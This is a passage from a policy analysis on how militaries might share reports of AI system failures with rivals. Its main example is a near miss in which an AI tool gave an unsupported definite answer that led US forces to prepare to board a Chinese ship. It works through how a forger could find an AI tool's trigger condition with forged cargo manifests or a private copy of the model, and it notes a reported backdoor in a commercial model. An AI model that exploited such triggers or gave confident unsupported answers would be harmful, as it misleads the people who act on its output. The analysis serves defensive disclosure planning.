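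These templates are meant for civilian harm. A military would need to add whether anyone ordered the action, whether a check or luck limited the harm, and whether every unit now has protection. It would also need to mark who may read each field. CSET's question about a direct link is sensible for a database, but investigators could take weeks to answer it, and a notice has to go out within hours, so the notice form should allow "cause unknown".

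Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition suits the emergency channel they propose, but it would probably exclude the ship near miss, because no emergency remained once commanders had called off the boarding. It also leaves out gradual declines in performance. A military that wants to prevent accidents needs to report both near misses and gradual declines. Karson and Koh would keep intelligence exchange out of the channel, and a military form could usefully copy that limit.

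### What goes into each version

Each version in the table contains everything in the thinner ones.

| Version | What goes in | What comes out | Safety value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time and place, a statement that the event was unintended, whether the danger has passed | System, cause, units involved, repair date | The recipient can't prevent a similar accident |
| Cause summary | Class of cause, the check that was missing, any change in procedure | Trigger condition, software version, data sources | The recipient can't easily test for the same fault, and a later claim of malfunction has little support |
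| Condition report | Trigger condition in general terms, steps the recipient can take | Exact inputs, failure rate, location of unrepaired units | Engineers can't reproduce the failure or check their repair against it |
| Full report | Software version, test data, failure rate, results of the repair | Names, intelligence sources, unrelated capabilities | The recipient can't question witnesses or check the original evidence |

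Writing each version from a blank page is usually safer than cutting down the full report, because the writer has to justify each detail they add, as the disclosure policy's last test also requires. Someone cutting down the report has to notice every dangerous detail, and a reader who sees a black bar after "the system fails when" knows where to look. The directive recommends removing references to documents the recipient isn't allowed to see, since a title alone can reveal that a study exists.

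### The ship report in four versions

The texts below are illustrations. They use the known outline of the near miss with the Chinese ship, but the trigger condition and the changes in American procedure are invented. The notice might read:

> In April, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese merchant ship because of mistaken information. Commanders cancelled the operation before anyone boarded. They plan no further action against the ship.

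The notice would explain the aircraft to a Chinese crew that had seen them approaching. But if nobody in China had noticed anything, there would be no misunderstanding to correct, and the notice would reveal an operation that Beijing didn't know about. The notice doesn't mention AI, and that omission would look evasive after CNN's story. Its last sentence is a promise, so the official has to confirm it with the commanders first.

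The cause summary would add:

> An analyst asked an AI tool about the ship. The tool gave a definite answer that its sources did not support, and the analyst used AI to put the answer into a standard report. Readers could not tell that AI had produced the finding, and nobody confirmed it independently before preparations began. US commands now label such reports and require independent confirmation.

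A Chinese command could copy both rules the next day. Someone who wanted to plant false data would learn little, because people already know that chatbots sometimes give answers their sources don't support. But if the text named the database that analysts now use for confirmation, a forger would know where to plant a second piece of false evidence.

The condition report would add:

> The error can occur when a cargo manifest lists both a port that has handled nuclear equipment and valves with civil and nuclear uses. Shipping companies can reduce the risk by stating the valves' buyer and purpose.

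The condition report starts to help a forger in its first sentence, which narrows the combinations worth trying. Suppose there are 200 kinds of industrial part and 50 ports, and only one of the 10,000 combinations triggers the error. A forger trying them in random order would need about 5,000 attempts on average. If ten kinds of valve and ten ports fit the report's description, only 100 combinations remain, and the average falls to about 50. At ten false manifests a month, the average search would take five months instead of roughly 42 years. The forger would also have to notice when a manifest had worked.

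An honest shipping company mainly needs the second sentence. An official could therefore drop the first and write:

> Shipping companies can reduce the risk of a false alarm by stating the buyer and purpose of any industrial equipment.

This keeps most of the protection for ships. The recipient can no longer test its own AI tools for the same fault, and the United States loses evidence that it knew about the fault in advance. A forger still learns that industrial equipment matters, but not which part or port.

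Withholding the condition protects much less if the forger can run the same commercial model in private. The forger might then make ten thousand attempts in an afternoon, and the name of the model would be more sensitive than the name of the port. The private copy would lack the American intelligence files that the chatbot drew on, so the results might differ, but they would still narrow the search for the condition.

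The full report would name the valve, the port and the model's version, and include the analyst's question, the source documents, the answer and the failure rate. If the chatbot made the error in 18 of 20 trials, a forger would know that one false manifest would probably be enough. Engineers could replace the real manifest and intercepted messages with invented ones, after checking that these caused the same error. That would protect American intelligence sources, but it would not stop anyone from exploiting the error before engineers fixed it.

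### What the Gettysburg inquiry gave away and left out

The inquiry into why the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets shows that a released report can reveal too much and still leave out the useful lesson. The Navy released it in December 2025, a year after the shooting. It was written for the American public rather than as a warning to a rival, but any rival could read it.

The inquiry runs to 152 pages, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025), and Breaking Defense described the released text as heavily redacted. The Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments but left in much of the technical account, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* shows. Readers could learn that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones sometimes failed and how, that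 the link for sharing data with other forces had been unreliable for weeks, and that the crew had to reduce radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

An enemy couldn't easily cause the equipment faults, but it might be able to see a helicopter landing. The finding about training could also help an enemy choose a target. The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so an enemy that tracks ships could look for another cruiser that had recently rejoined its group.

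Navy officials then revealed more at a press briefing. They said that the identification problem was "across the board", not just on cruisers, and that the Navy was still fixing it. They had also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. An attacker could learn from this that the flaw existed on other ships and that some repairs were probably unfinished. By then the Navy had had almost a year to protect its crews, and nobody is publicly known to have exploited the information. Still, redacting a report is of limited use if the people presenting it haven't agreed what they may say.

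Removing the names protected hardly anyone. The ship's commanding officer is not named, but it is easy to look up who commanded a cruiser on a given night, and TWZ printed the name.

The Navy's short account has the opposite fault. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the equipment. A foreign navy reading only this summary might hold more exercises and miss a lesson that is easier to apply. The Washington Times (2025) reports that shortly before the shooting, a new shift had taken over the ship's control room without knowing that the identification equipment was faulty, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

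A better cause summary, again as an illustration, would be:

> Identification equipment on the ship was faulty, and the crew members who had just come on duty did not know it. Friendly aircraft appeared to them as unknown contacts. They did not use other information that would have identified the aircraft.

Any navy could respond by requiring each shift to tell the next what is broken. An attacker would learn that equipment sometimes fails and that tired people forget to mention it, as happens in every navy.

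### Checks before release

In the decision rule, q is the chance that a version lets a rival build an exploit. To estimate it, the testing team should try to find the trigger condition using the draft, public sources and the AI tools a rival would have. A second group should try with the public sources alone. If six of 20 attempts succeed with the draft and one of 20 without it, the draft adds most of the risk. If five succeed without it, most of the risk comes from what is already public.

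One failed attempt proves very little. If five independent teams all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With ten failures the limit is about 26 per cent, and with 30 it is just under 10 per cent. Few militaries could spare 30 teams of analysts for one report, but they could run AI agents many times. Copies of one model tend to make the same guesses, so 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 teams, but using several models would help.

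The official should also compare the draft with everything the government has already released, because facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. In the shipping example, three facts that each rule out nine-tenths of the remaining possibilities would reduce 10,000 combinations to ten.

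The cause summary about the ship doesn't mention a manifest, but CNN's story does. If an American trade office later published advice on how to describe valves on shipping documents, anyone who read all three would have most of the condition report, although no single office had released it. A military therefore needs a record of what it has told each recipient, including answers at meetings and press briefings, and someone has to check that record against what other departments and journalists have published.

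Finally, the official should check whether the recipient could act on the draft. Someone who has not seen the full report can play the part of a Chinese safety officer, read the draft in Chinese and list what they would change. Comparing that list with the repairs the owner made will show whether the draft still conveys the main lesson. Someone reading the Navy's short summary would probably list more joint training but not a better handover between shifts.

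If the reader can't name anything to change, a notice may do as much good with less risk. The worst result is a draft that reveals the trigger condition to the attacking team but gives the safety officer nothing to do. Cutting it further probably won't help, because it contains the wrong details. The official should start again by writing down what the recipient ought to do, then add only the facts needed to do it.

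## Choosing the channel, checking reports received and detecting misuse

Once reviewers have cleared a report, an official has to get it to the rival quickly, because a notice that arrives a week late won't stop the rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. The official also has to judge whether any reports the rival sends are true, and whether the rival is using the reports it receives to prepare an attack.

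### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced a channel. In the Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold an AI dialogue in November. The White House wording, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The different term probably doesn't change what the channel covers.

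It is unclear whether the AI channel covers military accidents. The Chinese text deals with the armed forces separately, after the eight agreed points, and commits them to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate steps, and describes the Chinese statement as light on details. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese vessel, either arrangement might apply, or neither.

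The planning suggests that officials had hackers and runaway software in mind more than weapons. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that talks were planned and that Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks. It appeared two weeks before CNN broke the story of the near miss with the Chinese ship, so the near miss can't have been the origin of the talks, though it may have added urgency. A commentary in Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), links the channel to the near miss because CNN's story came out two days before the New York talks.

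Governments have published very little about what would trigger an alert. On 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A commentary on Huxiu, citing American press accounts, puts the threshold higher, at a serious threat to national security, such as AI running out of control or attacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody has settled who decides whether an incident meets that threshold. The commentary also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the line was still a concept. Huxiu reposted the commentary from a personal account, so it is weaker evidence than the official texts, though consistent with them. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according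 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not visibly fill these gaps. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel or military AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a rule would not replace failure reports, because humans were involved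 at every stage of the near miss with the Chinese ship and still came close to boarding it.

An official who may need to send a notice about a weapon should find out now whether the channel's operators would accept it, and whom to call if they wouldn't.

### A civilian line or a military one

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs. In July 2026 Karson and Koh proposed a voluntary communication line between civilian agencies. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The agencies would use the line to share facts about malfunctions, thefts by third parties and similar shared risks, and would use other channels for clearly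 hostile acts by states. Staff would use the line routinely so that they were familiar with it before a crisis.

The case for a new line rests on the poor record of the existing ones. The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for a warning about a stray drone. China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on the separate Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh conclude that politics can disrupt any channel, but that military ones may be especially vulnerable.

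This record only partly supports choosing a civilian channel. The hotline that nobody answered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders, not armed forces, so its failures are at least as much evidence against civilian lines as against military ones. They also suggest that a notice of an AI failure might go unanswered. Washington said that the embassy bombing was a mistake, but a government that has just lost citizens to a foreign military may not want to hear that explanation from anyone, and a foreign ministry under orders not to talk will not answer a civilian line either.

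A written notice partly avoids this problem because it arrives even if nobody answers. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges such messages with Moscow, and Karson and Koh cite it as a possible model. A State Department official directs the center, with a serving military officer as deputy. For the AI line, they suggest a deputy from the AI standards centre instead. That makes sense for a runaway chatbot, but a military officer would be better for a military failure, because an officer is more likely to find out within hours whether a boat malfunctioned.

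The second design, by Godek and Karson Elmgren, appeared in September in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Elmgren also worked on the first, so the two are less competing positions than attempts at related problems. The September design is a standing dialogue that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. The two countries would adapt existing defence channels, including the telephone link and their maritime consultations, to deal with military AI in the physical world.

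The argument for this design is that it connects people who understand the weapons. A Chinese naval officer who may meet an American drone boat next month can ask how it behaves when it loses contact with its operators, and an American officer can probably answer. A diplomat would have to refer the question to someone else and might return with an answer that doesn't address it. But like past military talks, the dialogue would tend to close whenever relations worsen, and the legal limits on American contact with China's armed forces would apply to its more detailed reports.

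Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests a more modest starting point in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Agencies would first name emergency contacts for AI and build more formal arrangements later. One reason is what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about how advanced AI fails but governments have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao also lists notification of AI vulnerabilities as a subject for cooperation, which comes closer to a condition report than most proposals do. However, the article is mainly about frontier models and does not propose exchanging information about weaknesses in weapons.

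The two IAPS designs suit different versions of a failure report. A notice should go through every open channel, including the civilian line, the defence link and the embassies, because the official can't know which the rival will ignore that day. A cause summary or condition report can wait for a meeting where the rival's engineers can ask questions. Also sending a written copy to a named office gives the rival something to consult if the next meeting never happens.

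### How navies have gone over incidents together

American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other so closely in the 1960s that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for such encounters, including a ban on simulated attacks against the other side's ships. Under the agreement, each navy also sends information about accidents and breaches through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, and delegations meet once a year to review them.

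At the reviews, officers could support their complaints with photographs and film. Sharing this evidence revealed little, because a crew filmed at close range usually knows about the camera already. The evidence could show how near a destroyer came, but not why the captain had turned. Similarly, in a review of autonomous boats, both navies could agree on where a boat went without agreeing on whether the software or an order had sent it there.

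The reviews were unglamorous and rarely in the news, which probably helped them survive. They continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany in 1985, a dispute delayed that year's meeting but did not end the reviews.

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It provided for meetings, normally once a year, but unlike the 1972 agreement it contained no detailed rules for encounters. The two countries added voluntary rules only in 2014. Until then, officers had little agreed basis for judging who had behaved badly, and the talks kept returning to whether American forces may gather intelligence near China's coast. After the Hainan collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, the two sides held a special meeting in Guam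 in September 2001 but did not settle who was at fault. Public accounts of the consultations seem to contain little about what evidence officers exchanged.

Politics has interrupted these consultations more seriously than it did the American-Soviet reviews. China did not attend a meeting planned for December 2020, and each side blamed the other for a dispute over the agenda. China cancelled the consultations again in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren conclude from the record that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in it. That seems fair for ordinary years, but a fault that appeared in September 2022 would not have been reviewed for at least 19 months.

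Agreeing the agenda beforehand removes one cause of failure. In the Brookings podcast transcript *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. An unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has lasted seven years, which its American participants attribute to mutual interest rather than trust. It lets experts try out ideas that governments can later disown. It would be a good place to test a reporting form on invented accidents, but not to hand over real failure reports.

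### Terms of the exchange

According to Huxiu, China insists on reciprocity partly because it is concerned that one side alone will define what the other has to report. Exchanging equivalent reports would ease some of that concern, provided the two sides agree on what counts as equivalent.

Counting reports is a poor way to judge whether an exchange is fair. A military that wants to receive more reports can send ten notices about trivial failures, such as drones with flat batteries. A military that flies four times as many hours will also have more failures to report, even if its drones are equally reliable. It is fairer to match the version of the report and the kind of system, so that a condition report on one side's repaired boats is exchanged for a condition report on the other's. Notices should be sent without requiring anything in return, because the sender benefits whenever the rival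 recognises an accident as an accident.

If one side sends a detailed report first, the other can read it and cut its own to match. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging hashes of their finished reports before the reports themselves, so that any later change to the text would be detected. Either side can still withhold its report or hash a false one, so it makes sense to begin with reports that would do little harm if the other side cheated. The terms could also set a 90-day deadline for replying to a warning, as civil aviation does.

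The recipient could promise to use a report only to repair its own systems and protect people, and not to publish it or pass it to other countries. Nobody can verify most of this promise. The engineers who look for a fault in their own drones may work in the same building as those who attack other people's. Microsoft's Chinese partners had signed confidentiality agreements and were still suspected of breaking them. Writing the limits down is still of some use because both sides will know in advance what would count as a breach. The text should mention laws that force publication, because American investigators had to release data from the China Eastern 5735 crash under such a law.

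The sender can make leaks to third countries easier to trace by varying harmless wording. If the sender writes that a failure occurred in "about a third of trials" in China's copy of a report and "roughly one trial in three" in an ally's copy, the phrase in a stolen document indicates which copy it came from. Both phrases are true, so the recipient's engineers lose nothing. However, a thief can remove the clue by asking an AI model to rewrite the text.

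Suspension needs rules as well, because in practice governments often just stop answering. The 1972 agreement requires six months' written notice before either country can end it. That is too long for an exchange of weaknesses, because a military that suspects misuse must be able to stop immediately. A better term would let either side suspend detailed reports at once if it announces the suspension and reviews it after, say, 90 days. Notices would continue during a suspension, because a stray drone is most likely to look like an attack during a dispute, such as one over Taiwan, that could otherwise close the line for notices too.

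### What a rival might leave out or make up

An official who follows the disclosure timetable will withhold trigger conditions until a repair is complete, so a rival that does the same isn't cheating. The terms should explicitly allow this. Otherwise each side will discover that the other has withheld information and treat ordinary caution as deceit.

Other omissions mislead more. A military that wants to sell a drone abroad might report only its operators' mistakes and leave out the drone's faults. It might also report faults in its old systems but not in the ones it would use in a war. A reader who treats the reports as a fair sample will then conclude that the rival's main problem is poor training, or that its new systems are reliable.

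A rival could also invent a weakness. For example, it might report that its anti-ship missile loses track of any ship towing a certain kind of reflector. A navy that believed this might buy hundreds of reflectors and discover in a war that the missile is designed to home in on them. The rival might instead target the recipient's own software by recommending a "repair" that makes a detector ignore a small, fast object the rival plans to build.

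The best protection against a false lesson is to reproduce the fault before changing anything. If engineers can make their own detector fail under the reported conditions, the fault is real whether or not the rival was honest, although they still need to test the recommended repair separately. If they can't, they have lost some time. Claims about the rival's own weapons are harder to check, because the US Navy can't test a Chinese missile to see what its seeker does. Claims about widely used software are easier to check. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database described a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the product internally. Outsiders with access to Claude can at least examine that claim.

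After repairing a fault, the navy can watch whether Chinese ships start producing the trigger condition it reported, which would show that they are trying to exploit the report. Some officials may be tempted to report a false trigger condition as a trap instead. This would give much the same information, but once China noticed that the condition had no effect, it would have good reason to doubt everything else the navy had sent, including the report meant to support a later claim of malfunction.

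### Why silence proves little

A rival that reports nothing may be hiding its failures, may have had none, or may not know about them. The US Army, for example, needed Israeli data to learn that the clock in its Patriots was drifting. Karson and Koh accept that neither the United States nor China has well-developed domestic systems for reporting AI incidents, and that poor visibility could cause confusion between them.

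Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's drones have two failures in a year and that its units recognise and report each failure to headquarters 20 per cent of the time. There is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that even an honest headquarters would have nothing to send, while a dishonest one would never send anything. If the official initially thought honesty and concealment equally likely, a year without reports should raise the estimated probability of concealment only from 50 to about 61 per cent.

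A rival's silence is more informative after an event it must have noticed. If its drone crashed on a neighbour's beach and soldiers collected the pieces, its headquarters knows about the crash. Not mentioning that crash should count as much stronger evidence that it is withholding reports than a year without any reports.

### Checking reports against one's own sensors

Huxiu contrasts warheads, which inspectors and satellites can count, with AI systems, where outsiders depend on the owner's account of how serious an accident was. Outsiders do mostly depend on the owner to learn what caused a military accident, but other people's radars may have recorded the accident itself.

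| Claim in the rival's report | Possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A drone crossed the border at 02:10 because of a malfunction | Radar tracks and recorded radio signals | Whether anyone ordered it |
| Boats misidentify vessels in heavy rain | Past encounters in wet and dry weather | Whether rain is the whole trigger condition |
| An error in combining two sensors caused the failure | None from outside, unless the system uses shared software | Whether this is the real cause |
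| A sailor now approves every shot | Little, unless the boats begin to respond more slowly | Whether sailors look before they approve |
| The fault is in a commercial model that both sides use | Testing the same version of the model | Whether it behaves the same way inside the weapon |

Agreement on time and place is weak evidence that the rest of the report is true, because a careful liar will get the checkable parts right. Checking a claimed trigger condition against earlier records is a better test. If the rival blames rain, for example, earlier records of its boats behaving oddly in 12 of 40 rainy encounters and 3 of 200 dry ones would support its explanation. The rival could have studied its boats' behaviour and invented a cause to fit, but that would take more work than inventing a story from nothing.

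The pattern of reports can also show that a rival is reporting selectively. Suppose a navy's sensors cover half of the area in which the rival's drones operate, and failures are equally common in both halves. About half of an honest rival's reports should then concern events the navy has already seen. If all of the first ten do, the rival is probably admitting only what it thinks others know, since an honest rival's reports would show that pattern by chance only once in 1,024 times. With three reports the chance is one in eight, which is very weak evidence of selective reporting.

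Reports of accidents that nobody else could have seen are therefore encouraging, but they are also the easiest to invent. The official should therefore give more weight to those that contain a lesson the navy can reproduce.

Challenging a report can reveal how it was checked. An officer who tells the Chinese delegation that its drone turned six minutes earlier than it claims reveals that a sensor was tracking the drone at that time and place. Photographs taken from a ship in plain view are safe to show, but keeping a hidden listening post secret may matter more than winning the argument. The officer can still use the post's data to lower the estimate of the rival's honesty without telling the rival why.

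### Testing for misuse

After sending a condition report, a military can check whether the trigger condition becomes more common around its forces. Suppose a certain pattern of radio signals used to make its drones' navigation fail. The pattern appeared twice in the last 100 encounters with the rival's ships before disclosure, and seven times in the first 100 after it.

If long experience has established that the pattern appears in exactly 2 per cent of encounters, the chance of seeing it k times in 100 is:

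C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k encounters out of 100. The probabilities for seven or more add up to about 0.4 per cent, so such a result would be hard to dismiss as luck.

But if the 2 per cent comes only from those first 100 encounters, it may be wrong. The true rate could have been 4 per cent all along, with fewer cases than expected before the report and more after it by chance. If nothing had changed, each of the nine cases was about equally likely to fall before or after disclosure. Of the 512 possible sequences, 36 have exactly seven cases after disclosure, nine have eight and one has all nine, so the chance of at least seven is 46/512, or about 9 per cent.

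A result with a one-in-11 probability of arising by chance justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for an accusation. If the rival misused nothing and the conditions varied independently, a military that monitored 20 disclosed conditions and raised the alarm at this level would have about an 85 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Collecting more data after disclosure helps only a little, because the sample from before disclosure is small and the military can enlarge it only by searching its archives. If the next 100 encounters also produce seven cases, there are 14 in 200 after disclosure against two in 100 before, and chance alone would still produce a difference that large about one time in 17. If the military had recorded 20 cases in 1,000 earlier encounters, seven in the next 100 would happen by chance about one time in 110. The military should therefore build that record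 before disclosure, and write down then what result would make it stop sharing.

A real increase can have an innocent cause. The rival may have fitted a new radar to its ships for unrelated reasons. The navy's own crews may have started noticing a pattern they used to ignore because they read about the fault. All seven cases might come from one ship in one week, which would make them closer to one event than to seven. Analysts can check some of this by running the same software on raw recordings from both periods, and by counting similar signal patterns that the navy never disclosed. If those have increased just as much, the report is unlikely to be the reason.

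The decision rule can be used to decide from the result whether to stop sharing. In its invented figures, x, the chance that the rival exploits what it receives, was 10 per cent in peacetime. The limits on x were 25 per cent for a cause summary sent before the repair and about 42 per cent for a full report sent after it.

When the 2 per cent rate is estimated from only the first 100 encounters, a split of two cases before and seven after is about 4.4 times as likely under the best-fitting level of misuse as under no change. That could raise x from 10 per cent to at most about 33 per cent. The navy should then hold back further cause summaries on unrepaired systems, but it could keep sending full reports on repaired ones. If the 2 per cent rate had been known exactly, the same seven cases could raise x to at most about 85 per cent, and the navy should then send only notices. The innocent explanations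 lower both figures.

Holding back a report reduces safety somewhat but is easy to reverse, so it doesn't need as much proof as a public accusation would. Microsoft reduced what it sent to some Chinese firms while the suspected leak was still unproven. The navy can also ask the rival about the signals at the next meeting, unless the question would reveal too much about how the navy detected them. The rival might say they came from a new radar, which the navy can check for.

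The test will often miss misuse. If the rival raised the frequency of the pattern from 2 to 6 per cent, 100 encounters would include seven or more cases only about 39 per cent of the time. A rival that wanted to save the weakness for a war would avoid producing the pattern, so the navy would see no increase. A clean peacetime record is therefore a poor reason to lower x for a fault that remains in service, however many encounters it covers.
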